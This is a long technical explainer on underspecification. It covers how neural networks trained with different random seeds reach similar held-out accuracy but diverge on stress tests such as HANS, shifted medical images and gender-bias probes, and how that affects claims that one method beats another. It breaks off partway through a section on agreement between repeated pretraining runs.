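A model can do well on MNLI by using shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a stress test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect three of them.

| Heuristic | Assumption | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
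| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half, where the hypothesis does not follow. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single answer, "not entailed", so guessing between the two possible answers scores 50%.

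MNLI contains few training examples that penalize the heuristics. Of its 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. A model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. The incentive to abandon the heuristic is even weaker than that figure suggests, because in 133 of the 261 pairs the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model can learn to answer "contradiction" for that pattern.

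Four models trained on MNLI, including one copy of BERT, scored below 10% on most of the pairs where the heuristics fail. A score that low is much more informative than one near 50%, because random guessing would almost never produce it. Guessing on 1,000 pairs gives 50%, give or take about 1.6 points, so even 40% would be extremely unlikely. A model that scores 0% has answered "entailment" to all 1,000 pairs, so it must be following some rule consistently. Answering "entailment" to everything would score only about a third on MNLI, so the rule must depend on something these pairs share. The obvious candidate is that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

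The pairs are not inherently confusing, since three linguists averaged 97% on a sample. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed, so their errors don't suggest they relied on the same heuristics.

The copy of BERT in the HANS study scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". With only one run, nobody could tell whether BERT always fails this way after training on MNLI or whether this copy failed by chance.

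### What the 100 runs showed

McCoy, Min and Linzen started all 100 runs from the same published BERT weights. Fine-tuning adds a small classifier that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels, then adjusts the classifier and BERT together. The runs differed only in the classifier's random initial weights and in the order of the training examples.

On the held-out MNLI pairs, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Given their error rates, they could have disagreed on up to 32%, but they disagreed on an average of only 6.9%, so they made many of the same mistakes. All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526.

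HANS gave a very different picture. The table shows the five templates in which the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Template | Premise / hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
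| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised / The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge / The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

None of the runs mastered these sentences, and even the best score on swaps, 66%, is only modestly above chance. The runs therefore differ in how strongly they depend on word overlap, rather than in whether they learned English syntax. The better runs must have been telling many of the pairs apart, and not just answering "entailment" less often to everything, because no run averaged below 93% on the overlap pairs where the hypothesis does follow.

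Accuracy varied much less on most of HANS. Where the heuristics give the right answer, every run averaged at least 93% on each of the three groups. Where they give the wrong answer, the runs' averages ranged from 1% to 14% on the subsequence pairs and from 3% to 24% on the constituent pairs. Accuracy varied more on one constituent template, with sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", where it ranged from 14% to 70%.

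All 100 models failed on passives, but BERT models trained with added HANS-like pairs did well on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI. A better solution was therefore available at the same held-out accuracy, and some bias common to all 100 runs led them away from it. The failure is thus unlikely to be structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, which would mean that MNLI rewards the wrong answer.

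McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima (settings of the parameters from which every small change raises the loss) and that BERT has no strong bias toward any one of them. The initial weights and the order of examples would then determine which minimum a run reaches. They expected more variation if the pretraining were also repeated, and D'Amour and colleagues later repeated it.

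### Template sentences and unstable scores

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) ran a broader study at about the same time, *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, with ten seeds per model. They tested BERT, two similar pretrained models called RoBERTa and XLNet, and an older LSTM-based design on a dozen stress tests for natural language inference. The pretrained models' scores were stable on the standard test sets but not on several stress tests, where the standard deviation, adjusted for the size of each test, was up to 27 times that on MNLI. On a test of numerical reasoning, the best and worst runs were 10 points apart.

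The gap on HANS was only 4 points, far smaller than the range of 0% to 66%. Most of the difference comes from averaging, because Zhou and colleagues report one score for all of HANS, and scores on most of its templates hardly vary.

They also tested whether held-out accuracy could identify the better versions of a model. During training, scores on the standard test sets rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95, but their correlations with stress-test scores were low. A developer who saves the version with the best MNLI score therefore can't rely on it having the best HANS score. Using part of HANS to choose which version to save raised BERT's mean score from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

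Part of the instability comes from the way researchers build stress tests. Let C_i be 1 if a model answers example i correctly and 0 if it does not. Over many training runs, the variance of the accuracy on N examples is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ_i Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)

The first sum measures how much the answers to single examples change from run to run, and the second measures how far they change together. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of answering any one of 1,000 examples correctly. If the answers vary independently, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1.6 points. If they all change together, every run scores either 0% or 100%, and the standard deviation is 50 points.

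For BERT on MNLI, Zhou and colleagues found that the variances of individual examples and the covariances between examples contributed similar amounts to the variance in accuracy. On HANS, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.51 points, but the individual variances alone would have given 0.10. Nearly all of the variation came from answers that changed together, typically on examples from the same template.

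The models do treat subject-object swaps differently, even though the test is repetitive. The 1,000 HANS sentences come from one template and amount to little more than one question asked 1,000 times, so the range of 0% to 66% may not reflect how much the models would disagree on varied text. But if the runs had learned different rules, their answers to these sentences would also change together, since a rule applies to every sentence of the same form.

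### Two basins

If the runs end in different minima, the loss should rise somewhere between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such rises between the same 100 models. They used linear interpolation, which mixes the weights of two models. If θ_A is the list of all the weights in model A and θ_B the list for model B, the mixture is

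θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A, and each point on the line is a working network whose loss one can measure. The barrier height is the furthest that the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

BH(A, B) = max over α of { L(θ_α) − [α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B)] }

If both models have a loss of 0.50 and the halfway mixture has the highest loss on the path, 0.65, the barrier height is 0.15.

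This measure can miss a hump between two dips. Suppose the loss starts at 0.50, falls to 0.40, climbs to 0.48 halfway along, falls to 0.40 again and ends at 0.50. The loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is zero despite the hump of 0.08 between the dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the greatest barrier height on any stretch of the line, which is 0.08 in this example. They treated models with small convexity gaps between them as sharing a basin, a region where the loss slopes down towards the same low points.

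They calculated the gap for every pair of models from the loss on held-out MNLI examples, then clustered the models by gap. They did not use HANS in either step, but the two clusters differed clearly in their HANS results.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 88 | 12 |
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy where lexical overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

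The 12 models in the smaller cluster behave as if word order hardly mattered. Those in the larger cluster are more sensitive to syntax, but they tend to do worse on the pairs that contradict the constituent heuristic, perhaps because a model has to recognise a clause before it can wrongly treat the clause as true.

The basins explain only about 30% of the variance in lexical overlap scores between runs, a figure calculated from the cluster sizes, means and standard deviations. Almost all the rest is within the larger cluster, where the standard deviation is 11 points. Models near that cluster's edge behaved a little more like those in the other cluster.

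Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths connecting the basins. The MNLI loss stays nearly constant along these paths, while the loss on the lexical overlap pairs rises and falls. All the models on such a path belong to the near-optimal set, so the 100 runs are samples from a continuous range of solutions with practically the same held-out loss.

Longer training might still move a run from one basin to the other. Juneja and colleagues tested this on a different task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They fine-tuned another 100 copies of BERT, found two clusters again, and followed the models through three stages of training. Models near the boundary tended to drift into the larger cluster, but those deep inside either cluster moved closer to its centre. However, the two clusters behaved almost identically on this task. Their mean F1 scores (a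 measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) were 0.436 and 0.424 on a stress test of questions with rearranged words. The claim that runs deep in a basin stay there is therefore well supported for the Quora task, but only a plausible guess for MNLI.

### How equal was the held-out accuracy?

The half-point difference on MNLI complicates the claim that the models were equally accurate. It amounts to about 50 of the 9,815 held-out pairs and is 2.5 times the larger cluster's standard deviation. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below the larger cluster's average. A developer who kept only the run with the best MNLI score would have avoided the word-overlap basin. The 100 runs belong to one near-optimal set only if the tolerance ε is about a percentage point.

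Strict use of the lexical overlap heuristic can't account for the difference, since the pairs that contradict it make up less than 0.07% of MNLI's training data. The models in the smaller cluster must be making other mistakes too. Juneja and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that these models are just worse in general. The gap between the clusters is clearer on the lexical overlap pairs than on MNLI. And across the 100 runs, models with higher MNLI accuracy did worse on the pairs that contradict the constituent heuristic, which a difference in general quality wouldn't explain. They also cautioned that the clustering used the same held-out pairs as the accuracy figures, so the two measurements aren't independent.

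Even so, accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs varied within the larger cluster, with a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 0.2 points for MNLI accuracy.

### Where the models diverge

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) located the difference inside the networks. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the lexical overlap pairs and stitched them together two at a time, feeding the output of one model's early layers into the later layers of another. When they joined two models at an early layer, the combined model lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, whichever two they used. When they joined them after about three quarters of the layers, combinations of a good and a bad model lost a significant amount of accuracy, while combinations of two good or two bad models still worked.

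The runs thus seem to share most of their processing, presumably inherited from BERT's pretraining, and to differ in how their last few layers use the result. The stitching test needed only MNLI data, so, like the convexity gap, it can show that two equally accurate models work differently before anyone has written a stress test, but it can't show which is better.

### Newer models

Most current language models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a large decoder 100 times and compared the results on a test like HANS. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and it used three seeds to test how seeds affect cognitive biases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on standard benchmarks and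 found that scores on COPA, a test of cause and effect, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Those models were therefore not equally accurate on the ordinary benchmark.

In the nearest equivalent, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 very small decoders on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models had to infer the map. Fine-tuning then taught them a new task, which was to calculate the angle between two lines that each join two cities. The four cities in a fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the stress test mixed the two groups.

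The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median model scored 89% on new examples of the familiar kind, but accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss poorly predicted accuracy on mixed groups. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 most accurate on these groups, about as many as expected by chance.

Yang and Park also repeated the fine-tuning of seven pretrained models with 14 different data orders each. The order affected scores much less than the pretraining seed did, except in models of middling ability, whose scores varied considerably from one order to another. In the BERT experiment, by contrast, all the variation came from fine-tuning. The published BERT weights may have been a similar borderline case, able to lead to either a word-overlap or a more syntactic solution, but the experiment used only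 one set of pretrained weights, so it can't show whether they were.

The loss barriers may not be typical of newer models either. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, and when Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned copies of it on MNLI, they found no clear clusters and better scores on the lexical overlap pairs. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) interpolated between pairs of states that had learned the same rule from different seeds, in 18 models. Even at the worst point in between, the models kept a median of 98% of the gain from training. But that test measured how well the models followed the rule, and two runs could follow it equally well and still differ on inputs the rule doesn't cover.

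## Stress tests of genetic, image, medical and text models

The 100 BERT runs show this variation on a single task. D'Amour and colleagues used one protocol to look for the same pattern in genetics, photographs, medical images, hospital records and text. They found some version of it in every field, though the evidence is much stronger in some than in others.

### The protocol

The experimenters run a training pipeline many times, changing something small each time, usually the random seed. They score all the models on ordinary held-out data to confirm that the change made no practical difference there. If the scores differ noticeably, validation is enough to distinguish the models, so the runs don't belong to one near-optimal set. If the scores are close, the experimenters give the models one or more stress tests.

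They check three properties of the stress-test scores:

- Size: the scores should vary more than the held-out scores do.
- Unpredictability: a model's held-out score should say little about its stress-test score. Otherwise a developer could simply keep the run with the best held-out score.
- Systematic difference: the models should differ in some lasting way, and not just because one run got lucky on a few examples.

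D'Amour and colleagues call this method conservative because changing the seed explores only some of the near-optimal models and can miss some of the variation among them.

Small stress tests can make equally accurate models look different, because scores vary by chance. Suppose two models have the same long-run accuracy, but on 10% of images exactly one of them is right. On a test of 10,000 images, their scores will typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points. On 200 images, they will typically differ by about 2.2 points, which could easily be mistaken for a real difference.

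### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as a patient's skin type, and scores each group separately. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the test photographs, a ten-point drop in accuracy on that group lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

A shifted test uses inputs from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from a new camera. Like held-out validation, it yields an average score, so it can show that a model fails but not why.

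A contrastive test changes one feature of a single input and checks whether the model's output changes as it should. For instance, changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a surgeon should not change which person the model matches to the pronoun. These tests show more directly than an average score what a model relies on. They can also expose differences between models that have similar averages but make errors on different inputs.

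### A network with random features

Before turning to real applications, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network simple enough for mathematical treatment. It computes

f(x) = Σ_j τ_j σ(w_j · x)

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights w_j are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the τ_j. Two large networks of this kind, with independently drawn w_j, have almost the same held-out error.

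The stress test adds one small fixed vector to every input. An experimenter who knows one network's random weights can choose a vector that roughly triples that network's error. The same vector barely affects a network with different random weights, because it exploits quirks of the first network's weights that the other doesn't share.

The experimenter uses the network's weights to construct a worst-case shift. Natural shifts, such as those caused by a new camera, don't arise this way, so the result doesn't show how often they will make equally accurate models diverge. An experimenter could construct a harmful vector for the other network in the same way, so choosing a different near-optimal network would only change which shift is harmful.

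### A thousand genetic risk scores

Neural networks are not the only models with this problem. A polygenic risk score is a weighted sum over places in the genome where people differ:

score = Σ_j β_j g_j

Here g_j is the number of copies of variant j that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and β_j is the variant's estimated effect. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so several of them carry nearly the same information. Analysts therefore sort variants into clusters and keep one from each. The choice of variant hardly affects prediction in the original population.

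D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for intraocular pressure, the fluid pressure inside the eye, by varying which variant represented each group of variants that tend to be inherited together. They developed the scores on British participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. The scores predicted pressure about equally well in other British participants, but their performance varied more in non-British ones. Patterns of joint inheritance differ between populations, so a variant that represents its group well in one population may do so poorly in another.

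The scores' performance in the British group and their performance in the other group had a rank correlation of only 0.135. With 1,000 scores, that is unlikely to be chance, but it is of little use for choosing a score. If performance in both groups is normally distributed, the score that did best in the British group would outperform a randomly chosen score only about 63% of the time when both are tested in the other group.

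### Fifty image classifiers

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned several copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. The stress tests included heavily corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing household objects from odd angles and in unusual places.

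The table gives the mean accuracy for each group of models, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

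For ResNet-50, accuracy varied about 24 times as much across random seeds on pixelated images as on clean ones. A run two standard deviations above the mean would classify about 24.5% of the pixelated images correctly and a run two below would classify 14.9%, though a developer comparing their ImageNet scores would consider them interchangeable. Accuracy varied much less across seeds when the corruption was a change in brightness. D'Amour and Heller also point out that a model's performance on one stress test may not indicate its performance on the others.

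More pretraining data improved accuracy in the BiT experiment but didn't remove the variation between runs. The larger model was much better on every test, and its runs differed less on pixelated images but more on low-contrast ones. All the BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment doesn't capture any variation that repeating the pretraining would add.

On average, two ResNet-50 models predicted different labels for 51% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16% on ImageNet. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 6%. The ResNet-50 models' accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points because they made different errors but in similar numbers.

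Some of that increase follows from the lower accuracy. Two models can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, so models with 24% error can disagree on at most 48% of images, while models with 74% error can disagree on all of them. The ResNet-50 models reached about a third of the possible disagreement on ImageNet and half of it on ObjectNet, a smaller difference than in the raw rates. ObjectNet also covers only some of ImageNet's categories, and the models disagreed on 25% of ImageNet photographs from those categories.

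### Retinal scans, skin photographs and later replications

The medical experiments used smaller datasets. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The stress test used images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between networks trained with different random seeds on the new camera's images than on the ordinary test set.

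In a second experiment, D'Amour and Heller trained networks to recognise common skin conditions and split the test photographs by skin type. Accuracy was stable across seeds overall but varied more within some skin types. This is among the weaker results in the paper. Each skin type has far fewer photographs than the whole test set, so chance would produce some extra spread even if all the models were equally good on every type. D'Amour and Heller explain that the skin type labels may also contain mistakes, because trained laypeople estimated them from photographs.

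Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) have since reported the retinal pattern with different data in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They trained a network with four random seeds on APTOS, a public dataset of retinal photographs, to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. They then tested it without adjustment on 1,744 photographs from another dataset, Messidor-2. Their main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference grades and 0 for agreement expected by chance. It penalises each error by the square of its distance from the right grade.

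| | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean kappa over four seeds | 0.882 | 0.410 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| Lowest and highest kappa | 0.873 and 0.893 | 0.327 and 0.455 |

The spread was six times as large on the new dataset. The worst run caught 16% of the 457 cases serious enough for referral to a specialist (about 73), and the best caught 35% (about 160). The best run on Messidor-2 had the lowest score on APTOS. The APTOS score would therefore not have helped in choosing between these four runs, but four are too few to conclude anything more from that ordering.

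However, all four runs did badly. The average kappa fell by 0.47, about eight times the standard deviation between seeds on Messidor-2, so most of the failure was common to every run, whether structural or due to a bias that every seed shares. Boumeshed and colleagues could not separate the effects of cameras, patients and grading standards, but they found that one image preparation step mattered as much as the seed. When they left out contrast enhancement for the Messidor-2 images, the best run's kappa dropped from 0.455 to 0.326, close to the worst run's kappa.

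A badly placed threshold also caused part of the failure. The network gave most diseased eyes in Messidor-2 very low probabilities, but still tended to rank them above healthy ones. With a new threshold chosen using labelled Messidor-2 images, the best run would have caught 67.6% of referable cases, but it would also have wrongly flagged 22.3% of the other patients instead of 3.4%. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from where each run's probabilities fell relative to the threshold, rather than from how well the run recognised the disease.

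In colonoscopy, *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports a similar but milder result for a network that outlines polyps, small growths in the bowel. The Dice score, a common measure of segmentation accuracy, is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. Over five seeds, the average Dice score was 0.915 and 0.918 on two familiar datasets, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.006. On two unfamiliar datasets it was 0.765 and 0.744, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.020. The variation between seeds was about three times as large on the unfamiliar datasets, but still much smaller than the drop in the average score.

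The size of the effect can depend on which part of an image the model has to find. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems for outlining brain tumours on scans from African hospitals. One system uses a detector to locate the tumour. Changing only the detector's seed affected results as much as switching systems did for the tumour's core, but far less for the whole tumour.

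### Predictions for individual patients

In hospital records, the misleading cue is the habits of doctors. They order certain blood tests when they are already worried about a patient, and they follow a daily routine. A model that predicts illness from the records can therefore rely on these habits instead of the patient's physiology. The habits predict illness just as well while they last, but they differ between hospitals and change over time.

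D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested recurrent networks that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. They ran a contrastive test at times when a patient's blood was checked for creatinine, the main marker of kidney function. They changed the recorded time of day and the mix of other lab tests ordered with the creatinine test, then counted how often a model's decision flipped between "at risk" and "not at risk".

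The number of flips in each direction depended on the seed. In two networks that differed only in seed, predictions also flipped for largely different patients and at different moments, so equal held-out performance did not determine which patients' predictions depended on hospital routine. The edited records are artificial, though, and a real change of hospital would alter many things together. The number of flips also doesn't directly translate into a number of missed diagnoses.

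Predictions for individuals can be unstable even without a distribution shift. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the same networks were trained repeatedly on the same outpatient records, overall performance was stable, but results for individual patients could differ significantly from run to run. This is the predictive multiplicity that Marx and colleagues describe, here caused by the random seed.

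Many of these reversals come from small differences in predicted risk. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, two training runs that put a patient's risk at 9.8% and 10.2% lead to opposite decisions. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) separately measures how widely each person's predicted risk varies between runs and how often the decision flips. It covers simulated patients and a clinical dataset, with training sets of 500 and 5,000 people. Flips were concentrated near the decision threshold and became less common with more training data and fewer sources of randomness. But as with the early case counts in the epidemic example, more records of the same kind may not make the runs agree about a patient from a hospital with different routines.

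### Gender cues and word overlap in text models

To compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each model 20 times per task.

One task was to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. For the stress test, the experimenters paired a sentence about someone in a particular occupation with otherwise identical sentences about a man and a woman. A model might score "A nurse is eating" as closer to "A woman is eating" than to "A man is eating". The experimenters calculated the difference between the two scores for many occupations, then measured its correlation with the actual share of women in each occupation. A model unaffected by gender stereotypes would have a correlation near zero. The trained models' correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

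Every model had learned the association to some degree, and the seeds determined how strongly. An auditor who tested a single model from this pipeline for bias could therefore report either a modest association or a strong one, and a second team that retrained the model with the same code might contradict the report even if neither had made a mistake.

To find out whether pretraining made a systematic difference, the experimenters used an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretrainings with the variation among fine-tunings of the same pretrained model. For five groups of 20 models the usual formula is

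F = 20 × (variance of the five group means) / (average variance within a group)

If the pretraining seed had no effect, F would be about 1. Suppose the 20 scores in each group have a standard deviation of 5 points. By chance alone, the group means would then have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the group means actually have a standard deviation of 3 points, F is 20 × 9/25, or 7.2, which suggests that some pretrained models lead to consistently higher scores than others.

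The 2020 version of the paper defines this statistic inconsistently. The main text puts the variance between pretrainings in the numerator, as here, while two table captions invert the ratio. Only the main text's definition fits the interpretation, since D'Amour and colleagues treat large values as a sign of systematic differences between pretrainings. They found large values for the gender tests. They gave p-values only to convey a sense of scale, because the data probably don't satisfy the assumptions of a formal F test. Five pretrainings are also a small sample, no matter how many times each is fine-tuned.

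The same design extended the earlier work on HANS, which tests models on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap. HANS scores varied both between pretraining runs and between fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model, and they were almost unrelated to scores on MNLI, the ordinary benchmark. How a model used word overlap therefore depended partly on chance in both stages of training.

### Claims that one method beats another

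Researchers usually introduce a new method by showing that it scores higher than older ones. If changing the random seed can move a score by as much as a new method does, the higher score may be very weak evidence that the method is better.

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed the alternatives, but only 13% of papers on classification and 10% of papers on segmentation ran a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. From these figures they estimated the probability that the true ranking was the reverse of the reported one. This probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation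 papers.

That estimate accounts only for the chance choice of test images. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the seed. For segmentation, the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

In the fraction, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each method's Dice score across images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and n is the number of test images. The new terms δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds. A larger test set shrinks the fraction but not the new terms.

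Sanchez and colleagues use s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01. With those values, the formula gives these probabilities that a method with a reported lead of 0.01 is really no better:

| Test images | Ignoring the seed | Including the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 31% | 34% |
| 500 | 8% | 26% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 24% |

With 62 test images, the main problem is the small test set, and the seed adds little. With 10,000 images, a comparison that ignores the seed looks conclusive, but about one in four claims that one model is better would be false. In their own simulations, Sanchez and colleagues found that a lead generally has to exceed three percentage points before such a claim is safe. In classification, even a six-point lead isn't enough when the test set has fewer than 300 images.

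Repeating the training helps more than collecting more test images. If the researchers train each method ten times and compare the averages, the seed terms shrink by a factor of ten, and the 24% in the last row falls to about 2%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed δ. Sanchez and colleagues took it from earlier studies in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, on test sets of 16 to 188 cases. Test sets that small exaggerate the differences between runs, and some of that variation is the chance effect that the fraction already counts. The researchers expect their estimates to be too high for large test sets, although they think variation within subgroups of patients may remain substantial.

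They also use "underspecification" more loosely than D'Amour and colleagues do, since their δ measures variation in the ordinary test score, not divergence between models that score equally. The added terms matter for claims about a method because someone else will apply it with a new seed. A hospital choosing between two finished models can ignore these terms if it tests those exact models on enough of its own patients.

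## How much separately pretrained language models agree

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT repeatedly with different seeds and found that the seed affected how strongly the fine-tuned models linked occupations with gender. Researchers who compared base models directly, before any fine-tuning, found that separately pretrained models reach nearly the same average scores and develop in similar ways, but that small ones often give different answers to the same question.

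### Collections of repeated pretraining runs

Such comparisons are rare because pretraining is expensive. The developers of Pythia, a family of open decoders, trained each model once because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing (*Pythia*, 2023).

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes an early collection of 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained from scratch with its own initial weights and order of examples. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers decoders, adding nine runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each of the 50 runs trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents containing 300 billion tokens. The seed changed the initial weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

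In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 different corpora, with three seeds for each combination of size and corpus. At every size except 1 billion parameters, the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the planned computation.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 on 210 billion tokens each. The runs differed only in their initial weights and read the data in the same order. Two other experiments suggest that varying the data order as well makes little difference. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0082 when the data order varied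 too. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that small models disagreed only about 4% more when both varied than when only the initial weights did.

### Average scores

The table shows how Madaan and colleagues' ten models did at the end of training.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score from guessing | Mean score | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
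|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 10,042 | 25% | 70.1% | 0.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 50% | 76.9% | 0.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 25% | 39.7% | 0.9 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 50% | 78.8% | 2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0% | 11.9% | 1.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.5 |

The scores are very stable. The two largest standard deviations come from the two smallest tests, where a few changed answers can move the score. The MMLU result is uninformative because the models did barely better than guessing.

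Runs with similar scores can still get different questions right. Suppose the seed decided the outcome on 6% of HellaSwag questions, and each run had an even chance of getting each of those right. The scores would then have a standard deviation of 0.12 points, as Madaan and colleagues measured, but any two runs would differ on about 300 questions. The true number could be higher if runs that gain on some questions tend to lose on others. It can't be determined from Madaan and colleagues' results, because they report scores and not agreement on individual answers. A standard deviation also wouldn't show whether the scores fell into two separate groups.

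Other studies of similarly sized models also find small differences in scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the scores of three seeds at 3 billion parameters spanned 1.6 points on the grammar test BLiMP. At 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations as high as 2 points for some corpora. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the highest of many such estimates is likely to be too high.

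Some of this variation is the same kind of noise that appears within a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. The models' scores differed most on largely the same benchmarks where a single model's score fluctuated most towards the end of training. On ARC Challenge, for example, one model's score varied by up to 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints (saved versions).

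### Agreement on individual answers

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two models would produce by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

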